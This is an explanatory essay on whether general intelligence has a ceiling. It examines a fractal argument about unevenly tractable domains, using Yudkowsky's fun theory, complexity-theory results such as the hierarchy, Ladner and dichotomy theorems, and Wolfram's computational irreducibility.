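# Does General Intelligence Ever Run Out of Room to Improve? The Argument from Unevenly Tractable Domains

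## What it would mean for intelligence to have a ceiling

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and act well in many kinds of task, including kinds for which neither evolution nor a designer prepared the learner. Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether this capacity has a ceiling, a level past which being much smarter would hardly improve performance. One argument against a ceiling starts from the observation that some problems can be solved with a little thought while others can't be solved with any amount of it. If easy and hard problems are mixed together at every scale of detail, a more general mind should always find something further that it can master. The argument depends on several words, including "general", "domain" and "ceiling", that different writers use for different things.

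### General intelligence as a matter of degree

General and narrow intelligence differ by degree. A program that tells cats from dogs can classify new photographs if they resemble the ones it was trained on. A robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have to handle situations its designers never foresaw. People take on tasks that none of their ancestors faced. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, puts all of these on one spectrum and argues that even human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. He compares it to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved on the savanna and can also swim lakes and climb Everest, but they are useless on Venus and in nearly all the rest of the universe. Similarly, human minds are very good at packing shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and nearly helpless in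 four.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and condensed what they had in common into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes and acts. An environment is whatever the agent deals with, including a signal, the reward, that indicates how well things are going. Board games, exams and jobs all fit this description. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts the sentence among the closest that researchers have come to agreement, although Chollet, who also quotes it, sees no consensus around any single definition. If intelligence is success across a range of environments, one way to have more of it is to succeed in more environments, which raises the question of whether the supply of them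 ever runs out.

Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. He worries that a builder can make a system succeed at any given task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had trained on 45,000 years of play when it beat top human players, but once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Roughly, Chollet's measure is the skill a learner reaches, weighted by how far the test differs from the practice, and divided by the learner's starting knowledge plus the relevant information it received during training.

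It is natural to think of an efficiency as having an optimum, because a given body of evidence holds only so much information about the right answer, and a learner that has extracted all of it cannot improve further. The 2019 paper uses this ideal to measure experience, defining it at each step as the amount by which an optimally intelligent learner could have narrowed down the solution. Chollet said only, in that paper, that there was no reason in advance to take human efficiency as the upper bound. In 2026 he claimed that an optimum exists for intelligence as a whole.

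Neither definition settles the question by itself. The range of tasks in Chollet's version may be infinite, which raises the question of breadth again. The universal intelligence score, the formula Legg and Hutter built from their definition, has a maximum of one, however many environments it includes.

### Domains, tractability, headroom and saturation

A domain is a family of tasks that share enough structure for skill at some of them to carry over to the rest. Someone who bakes good bread can soon make rolls and pizza bases, but baking doesn't help them speak Portuguese. Where one domain ends and another begins depends partly on the learner. People play chess using planning, perception and memory, which they also use for other tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on searching through moves, and Chollet points out that neither the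 program nor the knowledge its builders gained carried over to anything except similar board games. The number of domains therefore depends on the kind of learner, and any claim that the number is endless should take the learner into account.

A domain is tractable if a physical system could solve its tasks well enough to be useful with the time, memory and data it could have. Anyone can find the right key on a ring of twenty by trying each in turn. The same method is certain to find a random thirty-character password eventually, but no computer anyone could build would last long enough to finish. Legg and Hutter similarly observe that blindly trying a vast number of possibilities might solve a hard problem in the very long run, so intelligence has to do with how quickly an agent learns and adapts.

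The words "well enough to be useful" also matter. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter notes that a machine could in theory play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end of the game. He considers that search infeasible in practice, though he concedes in an aside that the universe might contain enough matter to build such a machine. Chess is still tractable, because programs play it extremely well without playing it perfectly.

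Headroom is the distance between a system's present performance and the best that any system could achieve. That best can fall well short of perfection, as in a game that Legg and Hutter describe. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and none or two a quarter of the time each. The best policy is to guess one head in every round, which earns 50 cents a round on average. A player who picks among the three answers at random earns about 33 cents, and so has about 17 cents of headroom. No player can average more than 50 cents, however intelligent.

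If the coins are biased, the player again has some room to improve. Suppose each coin lands heads nine times in ten. A player who keeps a tally and switches to guessing two heads will be right 81% of the time, compared with 18% for one who keeps guessing one head. Once the player has noticed the bias and switched, no further improvement is possible.

Saturation is the state in which further increases in intelligence bring gains that shrink towards nothing. Hutter uses the example of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Two careful adults draw every game, and replacing either with a more intelligent player would still produce a draw. Chess saturates more slowly. A best strategy sets the limit, and players can keep getting closer to it without reaching it. But a mind that can no longer improve at chess can turn to other domains. Whether general intelligence has a ceiling therefore depends on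 what other domains there are, and saturation in one domain, or even a thousand, is not enough to establish one.

### What a coastline has to do with problems

The idea that there is always something else draws on an image from geometry. In *How long is the coast of Britain?*, Mandelbrot (1967) considered measuring a coast by walking a pair of dividers along a map. When the points of the dividers are closer together, they follow inlets they previously stepped over, so the measured length increases. When they are closer still, they follow smaller inlets within those inlets. Each stretch of coast, when enlarged, statistically resembles the whole.

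According to the rule Mandelbrot took from Lewis Fry Richardson's earlier measurements, a coast's measured length is proportional to G^(1−D), where G is the step length and D expresses how crooked the coast is. For the west coast of Britain, D is 1.25, so each halving of the step adds about 19% to the measured length. For the much smoother coast of South Africa, D is 1.02, and each halving adds about 1.4%. Shorter steps also lengthen the measured outline of a circle, but by less and less, so the total approaches a limit.

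Mathematicians call shapes like coastlines fractals. The claim that problems are fractally uneven means that their difficulty never becomes uniform, however closely one looks. A region where most problems are easy also contains some hard ones, and a hard region contains some easy ones, with more hard cases among those.

Chollet gives an example of two tasks whose instructions differ by one word, yet people do one very well and the other badly. People shown a small number of points on a page can quickly find a nearly shortest tour through all of them. When asked for the longest tour instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow, which is to go next to whichever point is farthest away.

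A pair like this shows only what is difficult for human beings, whose eyes and brains evolved for finding their way about, and leaves open what lies at finer scales. Even coasts are fractal only over a limited range. According to a review reprinted in MacTutor's *Benoit Mandelbrot Books*, the pattern holds from hundreds of kilometres down to perhaps metres, "where geography stops and pebbles begin". Problems might likewise be uneven over an enormous but limited range of scales, in which case the supply of new domains would be very large but finite.

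### Three claims under one slogan

People who say that intelligence has no ceiling may mean that a mind will always have another tractable domain left to master. They may mean that a mind's total gains across all domains have no upper bound. Or they may mean that the next improvement is always worth the computing power, data and time it takes. It is easy to argue only for the first claim and then write as if the other two had also been established.

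Intelligence could keep improving forever and still have a ceiling. Imagine a telephone helpline whose callers speak an endless variety of languages. Half of them speak the most common language, a quarter the next, an eighth the one after that, and so on. An operator who learns one language a year, starting with the most common, will never run out of languages to learn, but the share of callers she can help will approach 100% without ever exceeding it. After ten years it is 99.9%. The eleventh year of study adds only one caller in 2,048, and her training stopped being worth its cost to the helpline some years before that.

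Suppose instead that the first domain brings one unit of benefit, the second half a unit, the third a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on. The gains still shrink towards zero, which is saturation by the definition above, but their sum now grows without limit. It grows so slowly that passing 10 units takes 12,367 domains. If each domain takes the same effort to master, a sensible agent gives up long before that, so the lack of a bound makes no practical difference. It would matter much more if mastering old domains made new ones easier to learn, but whether it does is an empirical question that we can't settle with a picture of coastlines.

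Some writers make these distinctions. The philosopher David Chalmers, in a list of obstacles to runaway machine intelligence that Hutter summarises, separates limits on how intelligent anything could be from diminishing returns. Hutter is careful about inferring an unlimited total from an unlimited supply of improvements. He calls the real world "vastly and possibly unlimitedly richer" than chess, but concludes only that the scale of intelligence may be unbounded in such a world.

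Hutter also shows how much depends on the choice of scale. Suppose we score chess programs from 0 to 1, with perfect play at 1. If we then replace each score I with 1/(1−I), a score of 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and a perfect score becomes infinite, although no program plays any better. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. Anyone who claims that achievement has no upper bound must therefore explain what they are adding up and why they chose it.

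### What forecasters have at stake

Forecasters care whether intelligence has a ceiling because a low one would limit how far AI could surpass human ability. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from the research institute Epoch AI, calls it "actually quite plausible" that automating all of AI research would quickly produce systems far beyond today's human experts, which assumes a lot of room for improvement above those experts. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, examines how much room physics leaves once AI systems can design better AI systems. Hutter argues that if people are already close to the top of the scale, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people, "but not incomprehensibly so". He doubts that people are that close but says he cannot rule it out. The ceiling's height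 matters more to a forecaster than its existence, because a high enough ceiling would not limit AI during the period the forecast covers. Even a low ceiling would leave machines with real advantages. Hutter notes that minds that have reached the bound can still differ in speed and in the information available to them. A machine that reasoned no better than a human expert but a thousand times as fast would get through a year of the expert's thinking in under nine hours.

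## The argument that new domains never run out

The argument against a ceiling on intelligence has five steps:

1. Domains differ in tractability. A physical system could master some of them well enough to be useful, and no physical system could master others.
2. The differences recur at every scale. However finely one divides a domain, some of the pieces are easy and others are hard.
3. A more general system can master some domains that are closed to a less general one.
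4. Therefore, at every level of intelligence, some domain that the system hasn't mastered lies within reach of a further improvement.
5. Therefore improvement never stops paying.

Steps 1, 2 and 3 are premises. Step 4 is a conclusion drawn from them, and step 5 is drawn from step 4. The wording is a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have published the argument in explicitly fractal terms, so it should not be attributed to any particular author.

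The nearest published remark is about knowledge and comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. In a passage from his 1994 memoir that Today in Science History reproduces, he said he believed that "scientific knowledge has fractal properties". However much people learn, he thought, whatever is left is as complex as the whole was to start with. For this reason he thought science could never explain everything. The argument about intelligence also requires some of what is left to be learnable, and Asimov's claim could be true even if all of it were too hard for any mind.

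### Support for the premises

How hard a domain is depends on where we draw its boundaries. The entry *rich domain* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, defines a domain as rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that we can't search through all of its best strategies and can't easily prove that a given outcome is impossible. Its examples run from tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, through chess and Go, to tic-tac-toe in the real world, and then to the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole. Presumably real-world tic-tac-toe comes after Go because a real opponent can be distracted, bribed or talked into a mistake. Two careful players have no room left to improve at the logical game, but a mind much better at understanding people might still find ways to win the real one.

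The claim that the differences recur at every scale is partly a matter for complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Human history gives some support to the claim that greater generality opens new domains. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that evolution can't have put the skill to build skyscrapers or moon rockets into our genes, so people must have learned it.

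Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, gives protein folding as an example of a domain that was closed to unaided people. A protein is a chain of units, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. The shape depends on how all the residues, sometimes thousands of them, affect one another at once. According to Towell, people can consider only about seven things together, and a notebook doesn't help much, because someone who has written down 500 quantities still has to think about them a few at a time. Scientists worked on the problem for decades, with supercomputers, before the AI program AlphaFold solved it.

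AlphaFold's success is evidence that a domain can be tractable even though people can't master it by thinking. But AlphaFold is a specialist, so its success isn't evidence that mastering the domain took a more general system. Towell also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, that no algorithm is best on all possible problems, and concludes that there are different kinds of intelligence, each with its own blind spots. If he is right, a new kind of mind might be better at some domains and worse at others. A more capable mind could avoid this by keeping the old methods alongside the new ones, just as biologists have started using AlphaFold without becoming worse at anything else.

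### Two gaps in the inference

All three premises could be true and step 4 false. Suppose that a mind above some level of intelligence can master every domain that any physical system could. Easy and hard domains could still alternate at every scale, like a chessboard on which each square contains a smaller chessboard, and people would still have mastered domains that apes can't. But a mind at that level would gain nothing from further improvement, because no physical system could master the remaining domains. Step 4 therefore depends on a supply of domains that are a little too hard for the current system but manageable for a slightly more intelligent one.

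Some domains may well stay out of reach at every level of intelligence. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, gives the example of trying to predict what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine will do. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. The post suggests that people would be hopeless at this task, and takes that as a reason to doubt that human beings are very general. A much smarter mind might be nearly as hopeless, if there is no quicker way to find out than to run the machine.

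We can close the gap by replacing the third premise with a stronger one: for every system, however general, there is a more general one that can master something the first cannot. Step 4 then follows. But the stronger premise is almost the same claim as step 4, so anyone who doubts one will doubt the other. The evidence for it also comes entirely from the low end of the scale, from apes, people and a few machines. And if the universe holds only a limited amount of usable matter and energy, there is a largest machine that anything could build, and the premise is false for that machine. Even then, the argument might show that intelligence can improve a very long way.

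The other gap is between steps 4 and 5, because a domain can be within reach but worth very little. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines someone who succeeds more than half the time at tasks where most very smart people have less than a 5% chance. This person would have a huge advantage, but would still have less than a 1% chance at plenty of slightly harder tasks, since, as the writer puts it, "There's no limit to how hard tasks can be". This supports step 4. But the writer adds that the first minds to reach a new level of difficulty will probably find a lot of easy wins, so the value of being at that level may fall once other minds reach it.

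Others expect the gains to fall away much faster. Another forum post, *why do people think intelligence will be easy*, guesses that the returns on extra thinking and computing power drop steeply just beyond the human frontier, and calls it baffling that so many people expect them to hold up there. It says this guess rests on thought experiments and intuition, as the opposite guess usually does.

Step 5 also leaves out costs. Even if we grant step 4 and assume that every new domain is worth something, an improvement might still cost more than it brings in.

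### Yudkowsky's fun space

An early relative of the argument is about boredom. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, asked whether people who lived forever and could redesign their own minds would eventually run out of fun. He modeled fun as solving a complex, novel problem that divides into subproblems and sub-subproblems, a structure like that of Mandelbrot's coastlines. He wanted to show that a mind with infinite time could have an infinite amount of this kind of fun without needing exponentially more computing power for each extra bit of fun.

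But smarter minds generalise better, so they use up a given set of problems sooner. Someone who had solved a Rubik's Cube, which has three small cubes along each edge, might see a four-dimensional version with four along each edge as a totally new problem. Yudkowsky suggested that a much smarter mind would be bored, because it would see that it had already solved this. The person's two domains would be a single domain for the smarter mind. Greater intelligence therefore reduces the number of unmastered domains by merging some that used to be separate, and adds to it by opening others that used to be out of reach.

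Yudkowsky conjectured that the second effect is much larger. People get bored with problems that could occupy an ape for years, but they have far more interesting problems of their own. From the step from ape to human he inferred that "the size of fun space grows exponentially with a linear increase in intelligence". He also noted that the number of possible problems grows exponentially with the length allowed for their descriptions, since there are 2^n different strings of n binary digits. But he admitted that he didn't have the mathematics to show that the number of problems a mind can understand, or enjoy, grows at the same rate.

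The step from ape to human is weak evidence for an exponential law, because it is a single step and many different curves fit two points. It's also unclear what a linear increase in intelligence means without a scale to measure it on. Yudkowsky had a better case against the worry that each small addition to fun space takes an exponential increase in intelligence. There he made only the more modest claim that this was contrary to our species' experience so far.

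In the essay, Yudkowsky also considered "Food Space" exhaustible, even though tastes, smells and textures combine into a huge number of possible meals. On his account, even a space with that many combinations can run out if a mind can eventually get to the end of what is new in them.

### *Complex Novelty* and its critics

Yudkowsky's blog post *Complex Novelty* (2008) returned to the question in response to Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. In the novel, a character called Peer has altered his own mind to love woodwork and has carved 162,329 table legs. Yudkowsky found this horrifying. Peer had already written hundreds of comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain, and the novel seemed to imply that a mind could do these things and then have nothing better left than carving table legs.

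In the post he places the problems that are fun for a mind between the trivial and the impossible. As the mind learns, some problems become trivial and stop being interesting, while others that were impossible become merely very difficult. Some insights also depend on earlier ones. For example, it is easier to invent group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, after solving a Rubik's Cube. The post explains step 4 more clearly than anything in the 2002 essay, because it describes how new intermediate problems replace the old ones.

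Yudkowsky also relied on a weaker claim this time. He wrote that fun space might grow only as N², while the space of problems a brain can represent grows as 2^N, and there would still be "way more fun than you can handle". If N goes from 10 to 20, the number of fun problems rises from 100 to 400, but their share of all representable problems falls from about 10% to 0.04%, because 2^N rises from 1,024 to more than a million. That increase in fun problems might be enough to keep someone from getting bored, although he didn't derive the slower rate either.

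Yudkowsky then considered how fun space might collapse. There may be only so many insights as deep as parity, the distinction between odd and even that explains why some positions of a Rubik's Cube are unsolvable. A mind that had collected them all would move on to shallower insights, and eventually have only facts like 845 times 109 being 92,105 left to enjoy. He replied that any list of the insights people know about will be finite, and that nobody is justified in declaring such a list complete. This is fair, but it shows only that we don't know that the insights run out, and gives no positive reason to think they continue.

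Yudkowsky reluctantly offered the Busy Beaver problem as a positive reason to think that new domains never run out. The problem is to find the longest time that a Turing machine with N internal states can run, starting from a blank tape, before it stops. No single program can work out the answer for every N. Yudkowsky gave the first four answers as 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth, then still a conjecture, as 47,176,870. For the sixth he gave a lower bound with 2,880 digits. He took this to suggest that larger machines keep showing new and interesting behaviour that no summary of the earlier cases could capture. A mind with infinite time could notice all of it. He called the example suggestive but not conclusive, and conceded that nobody could carry it out in a universe like ours. This is a serious concession for the argument about domains, since a tractable domain is one that a physical system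 could master.

Some commenters on *Complex Novelty* doubted that the new problems would be worth solving. One asked what use it would be to solve the Busy Beaver problem for 254 states. Another suspected that the universe doesn't contain enough natural problems, meaning ones not invented just for the challenge, and couldn't see how solving one more arbitrary mathematical problem was better than making one more table leg. This commenter added that if minds could copy insights directly from each other, only things new to everybody would count. These objections are all versions of the gap between steps 4 and 5. They weaken Yudkowsky's own argument less, because a problem can be fun without being useful.

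Another objection was that a mind would eventually see all problems as members of one big class and lose interest in them. A commenter who liked visiting churches for their architecture similarly reported that, after a few, each new church was just another variation on a familiar idea. This may explain boredom, but it doesn't apply to skill, because knowing that two tasks are both "problems" doesn't help anyone solve either. The church visitor could roughly predict what the next church would look like and still have no idea how to build one.

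One commenter argued that even carving table legs could lead to something new. After tens of thousands of ordinary legs, the carver might find something crawling in a piece of wood and have to rethink everything he knew about table legs. The commenter put the chance of a useful result at about one in 162,329. On this view, even the dullest domain has something left to discover, which is roughly the claim in step 2.

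### Which minds can reach which activities

Ziesche, of Singularity University, and the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2016) tried to make the idea of fun space more formal in *Artificial Fun*. They represent each possible mind as a string of symbols and each possible piece of information as another string. They then define a true-or-false function, fun(mind, info). It is true only if the mind can efficiently turn the information into knowledge, and either the information is new to that mind or the mind enjoys working it out. A biologist who finds a new beetle by her usual methods has fun because the information is new. Euler had fun working out a new proof that there are infinitely many primes, though he already knew the result from Euclid's proof. Washing the dishes normally offers neither new information nor the enjoyment of working something out.

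We can picture the function as an infinite table, with a row for each mind and a column for each piece of information. Fun space is infinite if infinitely many entries are marked true. Ziesche and Yampolskiy say they can't prove that this is the case. There are infinitely many pieces of information, but possibly only finitely many true entries. They also have no formal answer to whether human minds can reach an infinite part of fun space, and they think it almost certain that not all human minds can. They argue that the reachable part has grown over history, because technology has given people more to do and more time to do it. It's reasonable to expect this growth to continue for a while, but it can't show that the reachable part is infinite.

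The table helps show that endless improvement neither requires an endless supply of novelty nor follows from one. Suppose the least intelligent mind can enjoy one piece of information, the next mind two, the next three, and so on. Each mind has only a finite amount of fun available but would gain from becoming the next, as step 4 requires. Now suppose instead that a fairly simple mind can enjoy every even-numbered string and that no smarter mind can enjoy anything more. The simple mind will never run out of fun, but it has no reason to improve. The biologist is a bit like this mind if there are always more beetles to find by the same methods.

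The table's entries also record only whether something is fun, not how fun it is. Someone who knew every entry would know whether each mind had anything further to reach, but not whether it was worth reaching.

### Why an endless supply can have a limited value

Two made-up examples show how much depends on these missing amounts, though neither is evidence about real domains. The first is the Koch snowflake, a fractal that starts as an equilateral triangle. Each step divides every edge into thirds, builds a smaller equilateral triangle outwards on the middle third, and erases the base of the new triangle. This replaces each edge with four edges a third as long, so the perimeter grows by a factor of 4/3. After ten steps the perimeter is about 18 times its original length, and it keeps growing without limit.

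The area behaves quite differently. The first step adds three triangles, each with a ninth of the original area, so the gain is one third. Every later step adds four times as many triangles as the step before, each a ninth of the size, so every gain is 4/9 of the previous one. The gains add up to

(1/3) / (1 − 4/9) = 3/5

of the original area, and the snowflake never exceeds 8/5 of the first triangle. The tenth step adds 786,432 new triangles, which together come to about 0.02% of the original area. If each triangle stands for a new domain, and its area for what the domain is worth, then new domains never run out and their total value stays below a fixed limit. Someone who measured value by the perimeter would look at the same snowflake and conclude that there was no limit at all.

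The second example makes the value of each domain adjustable. Suppose level n of intelligence, counting from n = 0, opens 2^n new domains, each worth w^n. Together they are worth (2w)^n. The table shows the results for three values of w.

| w | Worth of one domain at level 10 | Worth of all 1,024 domains at level 10 | Total for levels 0 to 10 | If the levels continue forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
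| 1/4 | about 0.000001 | about 0.001 | 1.999 | The total never passes 2 |
| 1/2 | about 0.001 | 1 | 11 | Every level adds 1 |
| 3/4 | about 0.056 | about 58 | about 171 | The gains accelerate |

In all three cases the number of new domains doubles at every level, and each new domain is worth less than the ones before it. The total is bounded if the worth of a domain falls by more than half from one level to the next, and unbounded otherwise. We therefore can't tell whether the total gain is bounded just from knowing that new domains never run out. Yudkowsky's exponential conjecture, if correct, establishes only the doubling, so we would still need to know w.

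The rate at which new domains appear also matters. Suppose level n opened n² domains instead of 2^n, in line with Yudkowsky's more cautious suggestion. With w = 3/4, the total would never pass 84, whereas with doubling the gains accelerate. The difference between N² and 2^N therefore determines whether there is a ceiling, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to avoid boredom.

The resources needed to master new domains can stop an agent even when the gains accelerate. Take w = 3/4 again, and suppose that mastering each domain takes resources worth 0.05. A domain at level 10 is worth about 0.056, so it's just worth learning, but one at level 11 is worth about 0.042, so it isn't. The 2,048 domains at level 11 are together worth more than those at level 10, about 86 compared with 58, but mastering them all would take resources worth 102. The agent would keep going if mastering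 each domain reduced the resources needed for the next, or if a single investment, such as a larger computer, opened a whole level at once.

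## Whether problems are uneven at every scale

The argument's second premise is that easy and hard problems lie side by side however finely we divide a domain. Complexity theorists have proved a good deal about how difficulty is distributed, at least for exactly stated problems. Some of their theorems support the premise, but others describe large families of problems with only two levels of difficulty.

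### Easy problems, checkable problems and the hardest of them

Complexity theorists rate a problem's difficulty by how fast the work of solving it grows as the input gets longer. Suppose one method takes n² steps on an input of length n, and another takes 2^n. For an input of length 100, the first needs 10,000 steps and the second about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that does a billion steps a second would finish the first in a hundred-thousandth of a second and the second in about 40 trillion years.

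P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps limited by some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. A completed sudoku is quick to check, even if the grid is enormous and took years to fill in. Every problem in P is also in NP. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers suspect that no such method exists, which would mean that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

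### What more time buys

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, that computers with more time can solve more problems. A computer can solve some problems in n² steps but not in n, others in n³ but not in n², and so on without end. Each harder problem in the proof is to take the text of a program, run the program on that text for a fixed budget of steps, and give the opposite of its answer. No program that always finishes well within the budget can do this, because it would have to contradict itself when given its own text. A computer with a somewhat larger budget can do it by running the program and reversing the answer.

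This is a theorem, and it doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. It supports the idea that every system leaves something for a better-equipped one to master. However, Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin each proved that for some unusual time limits, even an enormous extension doesn't let a computer solve anything new. The hierarchy theorem covers only limits that a computer can time itself against, but those include every limit anyone would normally use.

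More seriously, the theorem doesn't show that the extra problems are worth solving or that anyone could solve them in practice. A problem that takes n^50 steps is in P, but an input of length 10 already requires 10^50 steps. The levels continue forever, but a physical computer can reach only the low ones. The theorem is also about time, and a slow mind can match a fast one if it has longer to work.

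The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, in *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, looked for levels of difficulty by running all 4,096 Turing machines with two internal states and two symbols, which are among the smallest programs. For inputs of n binary digits, the longest running times that kept growing did so roughly in line with n, n² or 2^n, with nothing between n² and 2^n. The exponentially slow machines all took more steps than necessary. Most of them only returned the number they had started with, which another machine does in one step. When Wolfram picked the fastest machine for each function, the hardest functions needed about 2n² steps. The hierarchy theorem still guarantees that further levels exist somewhere among all programs, however large, but Wolfram's results suggest that they don't appear among the very simplest ones.

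### Levels between easy and NP-complete

Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that if P differs from NP, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete. One way to build such a problem is to take a hard one, keep its answers for inputs in certain ranges of length, and make the answer always "no" for lengths in between. Each range that keeps the original answers is long enough to make one more fast program fail, so no fast program solves the new problem and it is not in P. Each range of "no" answers is long enough to make one more fast translation from an NP-complete problem fail, so the new problem is not NP-complete either.

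The same method works between any two levels in NP when one is strictly harder than the other. So if P differs from NP, there are infinitely many levels between the easy problems and the NP-complete ones, packed like the fractions between 0 and 1. No other theorem comes as close to showing that problems are uneven at every scale. But if P equals NP, all these levels collapse into one.

Ladner's problem also wouldn't come up outside a proof. Researchers have natural candidates for the middle levels, such as factoring large numbers or deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels, but they haven't proved that either belongs there.

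The location of the levels is a bigger problem for the argument. On Ladner's scale, all problems in P count as equally easy, so the intermediate levels are all above P, where no program is fast on every input. Step 4 requires closely spaced levels among the problems that a physical system could master, and Ladner's theorem doesn't show that any exist there.

### A guest list with two options, and with three

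Satisfiability was the first problem proved to be NP-complete. For example, suppose a host needs a guest list that obeys every one of a set of rules, each requiring at least one of its options to hold. One rule is "Ann comes or Bob comes", and another is "Bob stays away or Carla comes". Computer scientists call these rules clauses.

If every clause has two options, the problem is easy. Suppose the host leaves Ann out. She must then invite Bob to satisfy the first clause and Carla to satisfy the second. She follows this chain of forced choices until it stops or produces a contradiction. If it stops without a contradiction, she can keep those decisions and move on to the remaining guests. Otherwise she tries inviting Ann, and if that fails too, no guest list will work. With three options in a clause, ruling one out still leaves two, and she may have to try both. Each try can lead to another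 such choice, so the number of branches can keep doubling. Satisfiability with three-option clauses is NP-complete.

A majority vote shows why the third option matters. Suppose three guest lists each satisfy every two-option clause, and the host makes a fourth list by inviting whoever is on at least two of them. The fourth list also satisfies every clause. If it broke one, it would fail both options, so at least two of the original lists would fail the first option and at least two would fail the second. That makes at least four failures among three lists, so one of them would fail both options and break the clause, which contradicts the assumption. With three options, the majority list can break a clause. Lists with only Ann, only Bob and only Carla all satisfy "Ann, Bob or Carla comes", but the majority list has nobody on it.

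Thomas Schaefer proved in 1978 that this kind of split is general. Any problem with yes-or-no variables and constraints drawn from a fixed, finite list of types is either in P or NP-complete, whatever types are on the list. In 2017 Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently extended the result to variables with any fixed finite number of values. For example, colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match is easy with two colours and NP-complete with three. In the extended theorem, too, the easy problems are those with a suitable rule for combining solutions into new ones, though the rule need not be majority voting.

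These are called dichotomy theorems, and they count against the idea that difficulty always comes in fine gradations. Constraint problems are a large and natural family that includes many puzzles and simple versions of scheduling. If P differs from NP, none of them falls at Ladner's intermediate levels. Easy and hard problems can still be very similar, since one extra option or colour can make an easy problem hard. But a mind that has mastered the easy types won't find a series of slightly harder ones to master next.

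The theorems sort types of problem by their worst inputs, and the inputs themselves vary a great deal. Suppose we generate three-option clauses at random for 100 variables. With 200 clauses, nearly every formula has plenty of solutions and a program soon finds one. With 1,000, almost none has a solution, and contradictions turn up earlier in the search. The hardest formulas are found near 4.27 clauses per variable, where the formulas change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable. That figure comes from experiments and from calculations borrowed from statistical physics, and mathematicians haven't proved it exactly. A simple count gives an upper limit. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so with n variables and m clauses the expected number of solutions is

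2^n × (7/8)^m

This shrinks towards zero as n grows if there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable. The arrangement of the clauses also matters. Even three-option clauses are easy if they link the variables in a tree, with no loops.

So a hard type of problem contains easy regions, and difficulty is uneven at a finer scale than the dichotomy theorems describe. This unevenness can't continue at every scale, at least as complexity theorists define difficulty. If we divide a family of problems until each piece contains only finitely many inputs, every piece is easy, because a program can store the answers in a table. Wolfram makes the same point about large Turing machines, which have room for such a table.

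### Wolfram's pockets of reducibility

Wolfram has also made a broader claim that comes close to the second premise. He calls a system computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he says that any such system must contain infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that someone can work out by a shortcut. On his account, scientific progress consists of finding more of these pockets. The pockets form networks, which can themselves be irreducible and so have pockets of their own. He thinks that a bigger brain would probably reach further into these networks, but that no finite brain could get to the end.

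Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Wolfram Science, the website of his book *A New Kind of Science*, describes one called rule 110, which can produce very complicated patterns. One can skip a limited number of steps when a pattern contains only a few well-separated structures, but generally has to run the rule step by step when many structures collide.

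In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find such shortcuts. The network had about 800,000 adjustable numbers, and he trained it on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour, 64 cells wide. Given the first half of a pattern, it had to predict the rest. It did well where the behaviour was simple, but usually got only the rough outline right where the behaviour was complicated. This is a small, controlled case of the unevenness that people notice in much larger AI systems. It doesn't prove that the complicated parts have no shortcut, because a better method might find one.

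The claim about infinitely many pockets should count as a conjecture, even though Wolfram states it as a fundamental fact. It is easy to satisfy if worthless shortcuts count. If a pattern spreads by at most one cell per step, we know without running anything that a cell 1,000 places away will still be blank after ten steps, as will the cell 1,001 places away, and so on forever. The argument about intelligence depends on an endless supply of shortcuts that are worth having. Wolfram is much more cautious about that, and says he doesn't think we have any way to know how many concepts would be useful.

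Another of his conjectures points the other way. On Wolfram Science, he says he strongly suspects that systems which look complex but have a shortcut for their whole behaviour are very rare. If he is right, most systems that look complex to us have no such shortcut, and a smarter mind would have to make do with partial ones. The philosophical paper *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that irreducibility doesn't guarantee that a system is unpredictable.

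### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorem that Towell cites seems to rule out general intelligence altogether. Suppose a predictor sees three coin flips and guesses the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four flips, and any rule will be right for exactly 8 of them, because each opening of three flips continues once with heads and once with tails. Versions of the theorem extend this to learning and problem solving in general. Every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each counted equally. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, explains that a method that beats chance on some sequences must do worse on others.

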